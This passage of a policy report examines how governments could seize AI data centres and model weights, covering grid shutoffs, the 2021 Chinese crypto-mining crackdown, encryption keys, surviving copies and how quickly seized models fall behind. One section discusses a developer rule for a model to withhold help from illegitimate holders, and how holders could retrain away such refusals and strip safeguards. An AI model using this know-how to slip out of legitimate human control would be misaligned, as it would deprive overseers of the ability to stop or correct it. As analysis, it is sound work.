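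The buildings and chips have more varied owners. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei run their own clouds, and the carriers have large data centres too. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has built its own sites and also rents space from specialist landlords. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind the developer DeepSeek, assembled a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. Smaller developers often rent computing power from one of the clouds. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, published by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes vouchers that local governments offer start-ups to help them buy or rent computing power. The vouchers typically cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost. Shenzhen, the most generous city, offers up to 500 million yuan a year across all companies.

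A raid on a Chinese developer might in practice be a raid on its landlord or cloud provider. That could make the state's task easier, because a cloud company with thousands of other customers has a lot to lose by refusing, and it can suspend the developer's account or reassign its machines without a police visit. But it would be harder to isolate the developer's chips from those of other customers in the same building, and cutting the power would stop their work too.

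A state should have no trouble finding the sites, because it can use records that officials made to save energy and plan investment. In 2021, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization published a list of new data centres that it had approved for energy quotas, with the company, address, number of racks and design power of each. Several had 3,000 racks and a design power of 18 megawatts. At the national level, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, a plan for greener data centres and 5G networks, describes both as strategic resources and public infrastructure.

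### The mining shutdown of 2021

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing the country has had to a large test of this power. In Bitcoin mining, specialised machines make enormous numbers of guesses, and the owner of the machine that guesses correctly earns new coins. The world's total guessing speed, or *hashrate*, is measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second.

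China once dominated Bitcoin mining. Rauchs (2021), writing for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, estimated that China had 75.5% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, so its share was falling well before the government acted. The estimates use data from four mining pools (services through which miners combine their computing power) that represented about 37% of the network.

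In May 2021, the Financial Stability and Development Committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan took measures in the following weeks, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). Many miners hoped that Sichuan would be more tolerant, because its hydropower was abundant and caused fewer emissions than the coal power used elsewhere.

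On Friday 18 June, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau ordered 26 suspected cryptocurrency-mining projects to close by Sunday. State electricity companies had to stop supplying the projects immediately, inspect their other customers and report the results within a week, according to *China's cryptocurrency-mining crackdown spreads to Sichuan*, a Reuters report carried by Profit. Verdict adds that the companies had to cut off any customer they merely suspected of mining, while officials followed daily reports of electricity use. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that the order also told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation", and a former miner told the news agency AFP that they had "closed everything".

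The measured world hashrate fell to 57.47 exahashes per second on 27 June, nine days after the Sichuan order, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China's reported share was almost zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that in the same month the National Development and Reform Commission published a nationwide notice that prohibited new mining projects and made success in preventing them part of how Beijing assessed local governments.

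More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software the machines run (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world at the end of 2025, and Philpot (2026), in an update with the same title, still ranked it third in mid-2026.

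| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| April 2021 | 46% | Rauchs |
| July and August 2021 | Practically zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
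| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

The true figure was probably never zero. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining in secret all summer, using virtual private networks to make their machines appear to be abroad, and had stopped using them once they felt safer. Other miners did move abroad, which largely explains why the world hashrate had almost returned to its earlier level by December 2021.

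China's hash rate grew even as its share fell. It was about 30 exahashes per second in September 2021, and Philpot estimates about 115 for mid-2026. Miners were not necessarily using four times as much power, because newer machines make many more guesses per unit of electricity and the two estimates use different methods. But it is hard to say that the state had eliminated an industry that was this large five years after the ban.

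Miners hid by using off-grid electricity and by spreading machines over many small sites. Some posed as data-research or storage businesses, according to Bloomberg (2021). Others had help from inside the state. The Party expelled a former provincial official in Jiangxi for, among other things, supporting mining companies against government policy, and Forkast reports that the anti-corruption authorities warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine. The authorities looked for unusual electricity use and for internet addresses connected to mining pools, but small operations were hard to detect. Fortune (2021) calculated that the miners found in Jiangsu used 0.01% of the province's electricity demand.

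Officials also made data-centre companies do some of the searching. In 2022, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization and the city's planning commission told operators to check their own sites and their customers for cryptocurrency mining, and to sign a pledge not to take part in it. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against them in the city's credit system. A government could use the same method to find out which operators host a particular AI developer.

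The campaign was still under way in December 2025, when central government inspectors visited mining sites in Xinjiang. An industry figure named Kong claimed that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline and that the network had lost roughly 100 exahashes per second. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that pools serving North America had the steepest losses, and put the effect of the Chinese inspections at about 20 exahashes per second. According to Hashrate Index's *Why is Bitcoin Mining Hashrate Falling?*, the authorities did not formally confiscate the machines. The owners kept the title but could not use the machines, which stayed where they were or went to warehouses that the government had designated and controlled.

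The mining campaign is good evidence that Chinese officials can get the electricity companies to cut off large, known sites within days. It is weaker evidence for what they could do to AI data centres. Beijing wanted to end mining and had no use for the machines, so it could risk damaging them, and none of the miners was a national champion with allies in the central government. The campaign also does not show whether officials could operate what they had shut down.

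### Why an AI cluster is harder to hide or move

A cryptocurrency mining machine is about the size of a shoebox, works almost independently and needs little outside data, so an owner can put ten in a barn and ten in a factory without losing much. Before China banned mining, miners there moved their equipment with the seasons to use cheap hydropower. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 rainy season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

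The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so developers normally put them close together. Clancy and Naugle say a training rack probably draws 100 kilowatts or more. The Shanghai sites on the 2021 list averaged 6 kilowatts per rack, so a developer could not simply plug its racks into an ordinary data centre. It would have to find a building with enough power in the right place, install liquid cooling and rebuild the network, which would take months even if nobody were looking for it.

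A large AI site is also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues list detectability as one of the main reasons governments can regulate AI through computing power, since large-scale AI work uses so much electricity in one place. A 100-megawatt site needs a substation that the grid company must build or approve, and rows of cooling equipment that are visible in satellite pictures. In Jiangsu, the electricity companies were looking for a ten-thousandth of the province's demand, whereas they would already have a contract with a large AI site and bill it every month.

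This applies less to inference, which needs far fewer chips. Clancy and Naugle put inference racks at only 15 to 30 kilowatts each, and a few in an office building would look much like an ordinary business's server room. A developer could therefore use the miners' methods to keep a model running in secret, at least on a small scale, but could not train a successor that way.

Data centres cannot be moved, so they are exposed to military attack as well as to the police. Clancy and Naugle recount that on 1 March 2026 Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a drone shot down by defenders damaged a third in Bahrain. Relatively cheap drones were enough to put the buildings out of action and cause regional outages. Iran later threatened to destroy the Stargate data centre in the Emirates, which reportedly cost 30 billion dollars, but did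 not carry out the threat. A government that controls the land would have little reason to attack a data centre, because it can send an electrician to cut the power.

### On-site generation and the Texas law

A developer can reduce its dependence on the grid by producing its own electricity. In the United States, where new grid connections can take years, several developers, including xAI in Memphis, have installed gas turbines next to their data centres. A site with its own gas plant would keep running if the grid company disconnected it, but the gas usually comes through a pipeline, which can also be shut off. In China, the main gas pipelines belong to PipeChina, another state company.

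Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel deliveries, and rules that China introduced in 2025 let some renewable plants supply a single user over a dedicated line. But running a large cluster on these alone would take an enormous amount of land and batteries, since the chips work through the night and on windless days. A private coal plant, like those some Chinese aluminium producers run, would work better. With a few weeks of coal in its yard, it could keep a data centre going much longer than diesel tanks could. Officials would then have a second site to take over, but the coal plant is as easy to find as the data centre, and police can enter it.

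Texas shows how a government can control large electricity users without owning the grid. In June 2025 it passed Senate Bill 6, which mainly concerns users that draw 75 megawatts or more. For those that connect after the end of 2025, the utility must ensure there is equipment to disconnect them remotely when a power shortage forces the grid operator to impose blackouts. In less extreme emergencies, the operator can, after reasonable notice, direct large users to reduce their demand or switch to their own backup generators.

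Texas legislators wanted to keep homes supplied with electricity during a shortage. They gave nobody the power to disconnect a data centre because of what its owner does with the computers, and a company could sue a utility that tried. But the law puts a remote switch on every new large site, and a later legislature could let officials use it for other reasons. The power to disconnect is also limited because a data centre can keep running on its own backup diesel generators. This protects the grid just as well as shutting down, but a state that wanted to stop the computing would have to forbid it too.

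Reducing an AI site's power demand abruptly is still a practical problem. Ethan Vera, a Luxor executive whom Philpot interviewed, says that miners can switch off instantly when electricity is short, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do". His company sells services to miners, so he has an interest in the comparison. He is also describing switching off without serious inconvenience to the owner. A hostile government would not care about that inconvenience, although its grid engineers might want to reduce the load in stages, because losing hundreds of megawatts of demand in an instant can disturb the rest of the network.

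Washington would find it harder than Beijing to give these orders informally. Private companies own most of America's power lines and fibre, and their lawyers would ask for the legal basis of an order to disconnect a customer. In the Anthropic dispute, the government relied on contracts, blacklisting and export controls, and there was no public sign that it considered cutting off electricity. A president with a clear statute or a court order could still get a site disconnected quickly. Without either, he would need the cooperation of a utility, which its customer might later sue.

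### Entering the building

A state that only wants to stop a system can do so easily once it knows where the machines are. The grid company disconnects the site, the police keep fuel tankers out, and someone goes in to turn off the backup generators. If the model runs at several sites, officials have to do this at each one, preferably at the same time, so that the developer cannot move the work between them.

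A state that wants to use the system has to be more careful. It would do best to cut the outside network links first, leave the power and cooling on, and then send in guards before anyone could wipe a disk. The guards would also have to search everyone leaving for drives that might hold the weights. The state would need to keep the technicians who run the pumps and electrical equipment. They often work for the landlord or the cloud provider, so they may feel no particular loyalty to the developer, and their jobs are much the same whoever owns the chips.

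A competent police force could do all of this with help from a state-owned utility, especially in China. If the seizure succeeds, the state has a powered and cooled cluster, cut off from the outside, with the weights somewhere on its disks. It can keep the system off for as long as it holds the site. To use the model, it also needs the keys that unlock the weights and engineers who know how to run them.

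## Turning seized hardware into a working AI system

After the raid, officials have to find the weights, decrypt them and get the software running before anyone can use the model. This might take an afternoon if the developer's engineers help, but it might never happen if they refuse and the keys are somewhere else.

### Finding the right files

A large model is usually stored in many pieces. The published copy of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A developer's storage probably also contains abandoned experiments, smaller versions and months of checkpoints, many of them under internal code names. Outsiders could narrow the search for the right files by size and date, but an engineer who worked on the model could point to the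 right folder immediately.

The models officers can seize also depend on which data centre they enter. Data centres that serve customers hold the models in current use. A training site may hold only checkpoints from an unfinished run, which could already be better than any model on sale or could be nearly useless.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is much bigger than the finished weights, because it also stores several running figures that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. With one common method, the checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter instead of two, so the two-trillion-parameter model described earlier would need 28 terabytes instead of four. Officials can use the model without the extra figures, but they need all of them to continue training properly.

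### Encryption in storage and on the chip

Encryption protects the data on the disks, and no computer could break a modern cipher by guessing the key. Large systems commonly encrypt the files with one key and then encrypt that key with a second. The second key stays inside a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, which may be in another building. When a server starts, it sends the module a request to decrypt the file key.

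An ordinary AI chip can compute only on unencrypted numbers, so a running model's weights sit unencrypted in the chips' memory. A state raiding a data centre therefore has a reason to leave the power on. Cutting the power erases the memory, and every server must then obtain its decryption key again before it can load the model. If the power stays on, the state has an unencrypted copy in the building, though it still needs someone with the right access to retrieve it.

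*Confidential computing* keeps encryption in place while the model is in use. The chip processes the unencrypted weights inside a sealed area that the machine's administrators cannot read, and encrypts any data that leaves it. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, introduced this feature with its H100 generation. The chip can also produce a signed description of itself and the software it is running. A service at another location, which holds the decryption key, can check that description and refuse to release the key if someone has altered the software.

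Chip companies designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines and do not want to trust the owner's staff. It offers less protection against a state that has the machines in its own laboratory. Intel and AMD, whose processors run alongside many AI chips, have said they do not promise to prevent certain attacks by people with physical access, and academic researchers demonstrated such attacks in 2025. A government with good specialists might therefore defeat the protection, but it would need time and could not be sure of success.

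Developers disclose little about how much of their computing they protect in this way. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, described five levels of security for model weights. It said the highest level, meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer could hardly count on that help against a seizure by its own government.

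### Who holds the keys

A developer can keep its keys in the data centre, abroad, with its cloud provider, or in its own key service at another site. It can also divide a key among several people and choose how many of them must combine their shares to reconstruct it. With a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, for example, any three of five people could reconstruct the key, while two together would learn nothing about it. Police in Hangzhou could collect enough shares locally if three of the five people lived there, but would need a share from someone elsewhere if only two did.

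| Where the keys are | What the raid obtains | What the state needs next |
|---|---|---|
| In the same building | The weights and the means to unlock them | An administrator's help, or a specialist |
| With a cloud provider or at another site in the country | Locked disks, and unlocked copies on running machines | A second order to someone within reach |
| Divided, with enough holders in the country | The same | Several people's cooperation |
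| Abroad, or divided so that too few holders are in the country | The same | The consent of someone outside the country, or a way to put pressure on them |

These arrangements protect an offline disk better than a model in service. Servers often fail and restart, so some machine has to supply their keys automatically. Officers who take over that machine, or the system that controls it, may not need the cooperation of the people who hold the master key.

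If the key service is outside the building, raiders who cut the fibre shut the developer out but also stop the servers from reaching the service. Servers already running would continue, but any that restarted would stay locked. Reconnecting the site to fetch the keys would give the developer a way back in.

The state can also order people to hand over keys. China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the police and security services with decryption in terrorism cases. In other cases, officials could rely on broader duties to assist intelligence and security work, and an engineer in custody is unlikely to challenge the legal basis for the order.

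American courts can also compel a company to hand over encryption keys, as they did with the email company Lavabit in 2013. Federal investigators wanted information about one customer, widely reported to be Edward Snowden, and obtained an order for the keys that protected the traffic of all of the company's roughly 400,000 users. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied them as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He complied within days and then closed the service, which made the keys much less useful because there was no new traffic to read. Closing an AI company would not have the same effect if the state already had its disks, because the key would still unlock the weights.

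Encryption hinders the state most when the key is held abroad. The state would then have to bargain with the holder, threaten the company's remaining assets, or put pressure on relatives who still live in the country. Any of these might work, but the laws of the country where the holder lives might forbid them to release the key. Chinese developers say almost nothing publicly about who holds their keys or where. A company whose staff and machines are nearly all in China probably keeps its keys there too, in which case encryption would delay the state by hours or days.

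### Serving a finished model

Once the weights are readable, a few experienced engineers could probably serve the model to users. They need a program that loads the weights, divides them among the chips and feeds in requests. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for serving the model Kimi K3. The developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, say Kimi K3 needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips and recommend several machines for heavy use. Training clusters have far more chips than either figure, so a state could copy the weights to its own computers and run the model without the seized data centre.

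Companies already run AI models that they did not train, and they do so on a large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's interface for software developers handled at the end of March. The Fireworks figure comes from the company's own funding announcement, but even a much smaller one would show that outsiders can run models they did not train.

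A developer that publishes a model's weights normally also publishes a description of its structure, and often helps the makers of serving programs to support it. Companies that host such models benefit from this help, but officials who seize a closed model might not have it. The model may have an unusual design that no public program can run, in which case they would need the developer's own code. They could expect to find that code on the serving machines, but it might depend on login and monitoring systems elsewhere. Working around those dependencies could take weeks without the staff who wrote the code.

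The system also needs maintenance once the model is running. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* notes that an organisation running its own copy of a model becomes responsible for infrastructure, security and software updates. An intelligence agency probably already has people who can do this for ordinary software.

### Models instructed to withhold help

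At least one developer has written rules for what its model should do if someone takes control of it unlawfully. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model to withdraw its help and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or that the people directing it have no legitimate authority. Even then, Claude should not deceive or sabotage the people who hold it, or resist retraining or shutdown.

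The rule would be hard to apply to a seizure under a law or court order, because the new holder might have legal authority. It would also be easy to get around, because a model has little information about where it is running beyond what its operator provides, and officials would have no reason to mention the seizure.

If the model did refuse, the holder could retrain it. This takes far less computing power than the original training, and small teams routinely adapt open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the British AI Security Institute's warning that people with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Retraining might make the model somewhat worse at other tasks, and officials could struggle to tell whether they had removed every refusal. Even so, the instruction is more likely to delay the model's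 use than to prevent it.

### Keeping the cluster running

A state that wants to use the whole cluster has to maintain it. Meta reported interruptions to its Llama 3 training run that average about one every three hours on 16,000 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one roughly every half hour. In a large training run, a single fault can stop thousands of chips until the software or a technician isolates it. Failures matter less when the cluster is serving a model, since other machines can take over from one that fails.

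The technicians would also run out of spare parts eventually. Parts would be especially hard to replace for a cluster of Nvidia chips in China, because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips and Nvidia might refuse to support the cluster after a seizure. Officials could keep the cluster going by taking parts from some machines to repair others, but it would slowly shrink.

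The machines that manufacture chips depend much more heavily on their supplier. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by TechCentral, that the Dutch company ASML and its Taiwanese customer TSMC could disable the most advanced of these machines if China invaded Taiwan. The advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest parts of a chip. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said ASML could shut them off remotely and had reassured the Dutch government that it could do so. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

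Nobody has publicly demonstrated the shut-off, so it is hard to know how it works or whether it would work if communications were cut. It is easier to believe that the machines would soon stop anyway. The same sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, and Techzine reported in 2026 that ASML says they need continuing maintenance by its employees. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

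AI chips have no publicly known kill switch. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and argued that they never should. Outsiders cannot fully check this, but Nvidia would lose a great deal of business if it were found to be false. AI chips also need much less maintenance than ASML's chipmaking machines. Most will run for years without a visit from the manufacturer if they have power and cooling.

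Sastry and colleagues list remote enforcement through hardware as a possible future policy, along with requiring several parties to approve risky training runs. A switch that relies on a remote command would be useless once the seizing force had cut the network connection. A chip that needed regular permission to keep running would be harder to use after a seizure, because it would stop when the permission failed to arrive. But whoever issued the permissions would have great power over every owner of the chips, and for Nvidia's products that would probably be the company or the American government. The system might frustrate a seizure of Nvidia chips in China, but it would do little to protect an American developer from its own government. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would be unable to switch off its chips against the Chinese government's wishes.

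### Building the next model

The people and materials officials would need for further training depend on what they want to produce. A few capable engineers could adapt a finished model to military documents or a new programming language. Officials who wanted to continue an interrupted training run would need the complete checkpoint, the training data, the code, and preferably people who had watched the run and knew what had already gone wrong. Designing a better model would require a research team.

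Finished weights reveal little about how the developer produced them. None of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla counted included the full recipe for the training data, according to Tom's Hardware. Raiders could take that recipe from the developer's computers, along with the training code and records of failed experiments. These might be more useful to a competent rival than the weights, because they would help it avoid repeating expensive mistakes. Officials would still need researchers to decide what to try next. For example, Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and computing power as others already had.

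Beijing could assign engineers from other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or Huawei, to a seized company. They would know the general methods and could probably learn the code within a few months. But their own employers would lose them meanwhile, and the original team's judgment about which ideas were promising might be impossible to replace. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a nationalised Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing, if its best researchers left or it had to work mainly for bureaucratic superiors. Nobody has tested this prediction on a frontier developer, but Chinese policy documents that emphasise recruitment and pay suggest that officials share the worry.

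### How quickly seized weights fall behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. If a state seized the leading model halfway through a seven-week lead, a better one would appear three or four weeks later.

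The lead is a strict measure because the index counts even a tiny improvement as a change at the top. Epoch AI acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant differences. The date when a model of similar quality becomes free to download matters more to a state that wants an advantage over everyone else. Epoch found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the closed frontier between January and late May 2026. That figure counts an open model as caught up once the older closed one is no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher.

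Later estimates are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Open models may lag further in cyber operations, which would interest a government more than most uses. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases that estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, while The Decoder reports that the British institute's tests gave four to seven months. All these comparisons involve released models, and developers may have better ones they have not released. Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so the true gap may be larger.

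The index gives a rough estimate of how quickly a seized model would then fall behind. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. If both figures held, a frontier model with no successor would be level with the best open model after about seven months. After a year, it would be 14 points behind the frontier and about six behind the best open model. A state that waited several weeks for the keys and serving software would lose a noticeable part of its advantage.

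A seized model can still do its existing work just as well after newer models overtake it. An agency could use it for years to translate intercepted messages. It may become less useful for cyber operations, however, because the targets can use newer models to find and repair their own weaknesses.

In China, seized weights would give a smaller advantage from the start. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and several of the strongest are free to download. In Epoch's June 2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was available only through Alibaba's service, scored 153.2. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, well within the margin of error. By this measure, officials who seized Qwen3.7-Max's weights that month would have gained almost nothing over downloading GLM-5.2. They would have had more to gain from Alibaba's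 chips, unreleased models and researchers.

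## Copies of the weights that a raid does not reach

A raid secures the copies of the weights in the building, but there are probably others elsewhere. Even a very large model is small enough to send to another continent before the police arrive.

### How large a copy is and how fast it travels

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes each one takes up. Two trillion parameters at one byte each make two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them takes about 27 minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, and under three minutes over one that carries 100.

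| Two trillion parameters stored at | File size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| One byte each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Two bytes each | 4 terabytes | 53 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 14 bytes each (a checkpoint from which training can resume) | 28 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes |

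These times assume that nothing else is using the link and that the disks can keep up, so a real transfer would take somewhat longer. Someone in the building could also copy two terabytes to a portable drive in about half an hour, at one gigabyte per second.

Someone who wanted to smuggle a model out could first shrink it by rounding its weights to fewer digits. Developers often do this, which is called *quantisation*, because the model then needs less memory and usually performs almost as well. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Nvidia describes its weights as using a four-bit format, or half a byte each. The published file is 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the 1.4 terabytes this implies, probably because some parts of the model keep a higher precision. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters and takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter or about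 1.4 terabytes at four bits, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

A useful copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* needs nearly all of its parameters. The model card lists only 104 billion as active at a time, but the model selects a different set for each fragment of text.

### Where the copies are

The training site stores the finished weights and the checkpoints. A careful developer also keeps a backup elsewhere in case of fire or equipment failure. Each site that serves customers normally has the weights on local disks, so that a server can reload them quickly after a fault. Every group of chips that runs the model also has a full copy in its memory. If a developer used 10,000 chips to serve a model that needs 8 to 64 chips per copy, it would have about 160 to 1,250 copies in memory.

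Cloud partners may also hold copies. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its unreleased and proprietary models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Anthropic relies on three cloud companies. Alibaba has its own cloud, partly outside China. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* lists prices for Alibaba's newest model in Singapore and Virginia, which suggests that copies of the weights run there as well as in China.

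### One copy or all of them

Extra copies of the weights make it easier for a state to obtain them but harder for it to be their only holder. Suppose there are ten copies and officials have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They are almost certain to find at least one, but their chance of finding all ten is only about 35% (0.9^10). With 30 copies, that chance falls to about 4%.

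The chances of finding each copy are linked, because the developer's inventory might lead officials to all the official copies in a day. An unlisted drive in an engineer's flat might never turn up. Exclusive control therefore depends less on the number of official copies than on whether an unrecorded one exists. Investigators could search computers for files that exactly match the seized weights, but they would miss a copy that someone had encrypted or rounded to a different precision.

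If a state only wants to stop the model, copies that nobody is running matter only if someone later runs them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that leaked or stolen weights could significantly weaken a government's ability to respond to a dangerous system, and recommend that developers have protections in place before they build one.

Competitors can also imitate a model without having its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. An imitation is usually weaker than the original in some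 respects, but competitors would still have some of the original's abilities even if a state seized every copy of it.

### Published weights and the change in China

Once a developer publishes its weights, seizing them no longer gives a state exclusive control of them. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but that companies that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement. Police who raided Moonshot the next morning would have found the same file that anyone could download. They could have made the company cancel its agreements, but the company could not have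 recalled any copies already downloaded.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its published model's training to make it less useful to attackers. On one of Moonshot's own tests of cyber skills, the published version solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, according to Metro Libre. If Moonshot kept the unrestricted version, an intelligence agency would have more reason to take it than the published one. If it did not, the main things left to seize would be the next model and the chips and people needed to build it.

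Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, so officials evidently did not regard the release of models such as Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He says China benefits from openness because foreign companies build on Chinese technology, start-ups attract investors and staff, and developers with few chips do not have to serve every user themselves while they train the next model. He expects officials to intervene only if they see security risks that outweigh these benefits and that they cannot reduce in other ways.

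Some Chinese developers became more cautious in late 2026. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November and kept the weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that the company promised to release smaller versions soon, and describes Qwen as the most downloaded family of open-weight models in the world. Ding and Anderson, writing for Bloomberg, link the decision to keep the weights closed to the government's October proposal to restrict exports of some advanced AI. They add that Tencent, like Moonshot, had reduced the offensive cyber skills of its latest model.

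The proposal may not be why Alibaba withheld the weights. Earlier in the year, the company had kept its best Qwen 3.6 model closed and then published the top Qwen 3.8 model. Webster thought the Qwen 3.6 decision was most likely commercial, because Alibaba has a large cloud business and can use its models to attract customers. Moonshot also published a larger model than Qwen4-Max after the proposal came out, so there was no general ban in early November. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing was making clear it could stop the releases but was not doing so.

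Alibaba's decision not to publish Qwen4-Max's weights makes them more worth seizing, because officials who took them would have a model that competitors could not download. The decision also suggests that the state could limit the number of copies more easily by telling companies not to publish than by raiding them. But this works only before publication, and the company keeps its own copies.

### The raids on The Pirate Bay

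Swedish police have twice tried to close The Pirate Bay, a website that its operators could easily copy. The site, founded in Sweden in 2003, indexes files that its users send directly to one another, many of them pirated films and music. On 31 May 2006, about 65 officers raided it and took its servers and those of other customers of its hosting company, including a Russian opposition news agency.

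The site was back three days later on servers in the Netherlands, although it did not work fully until 9 June. Its user count reportedly grew from 1 million to 2.7 million after the raid, helped by the publicity. The operators said their recovery plan had worked as intended, and they added reserve servers in Belgium and Russia so that the next recovery would take only hours.

The police raided The Pirate Bay again in December 2014. This time it was down for more than seven weeks, much longer than the operators had planned for, but another file-sharing site, isoHunt, put up a copy of the index within days. The Pirate Bay is still online in 2026.

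The Pirate Bay raids show that police can take every server in a room and still fail to close a service if its operators have a copy elsewhere. The same would be true of an AI developer with a backup abroad and somewhere to run it. But a frontier model would be much harder to restore. In 2012, a user fitted the essential part of The Pirate Bay's index into a file of about 90 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is more than 20,000 times as large. The website also ran on ordinary servers, while a frontier model needs specialised hardware, and its developer has to train a better one every few months to keep its users. A government that believed its security was at stake would probably also try much harder than the Swedish police, who were enforcing copyright law.

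In other ways, hidden weights would be a harder target. The Pirate Bay was only useful if the public could find it, so the police always knew when it had returned, whereas someone with a copy of a model can run it privately for years. The aims also differed, since the police wanted to close the site and had no use for its index. If they had only wanted a copy, the 2006 raid would probably have given them one on the first day.

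### What a surviving copy is good for

A copy of the weights is of little use without chips to run it. IT之家 notes that a single computer with consumer graphics cards essentially cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Webster says that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. If a state has seized the developer's cluster, the person with the surviving copy has to find another cluster to run it on.

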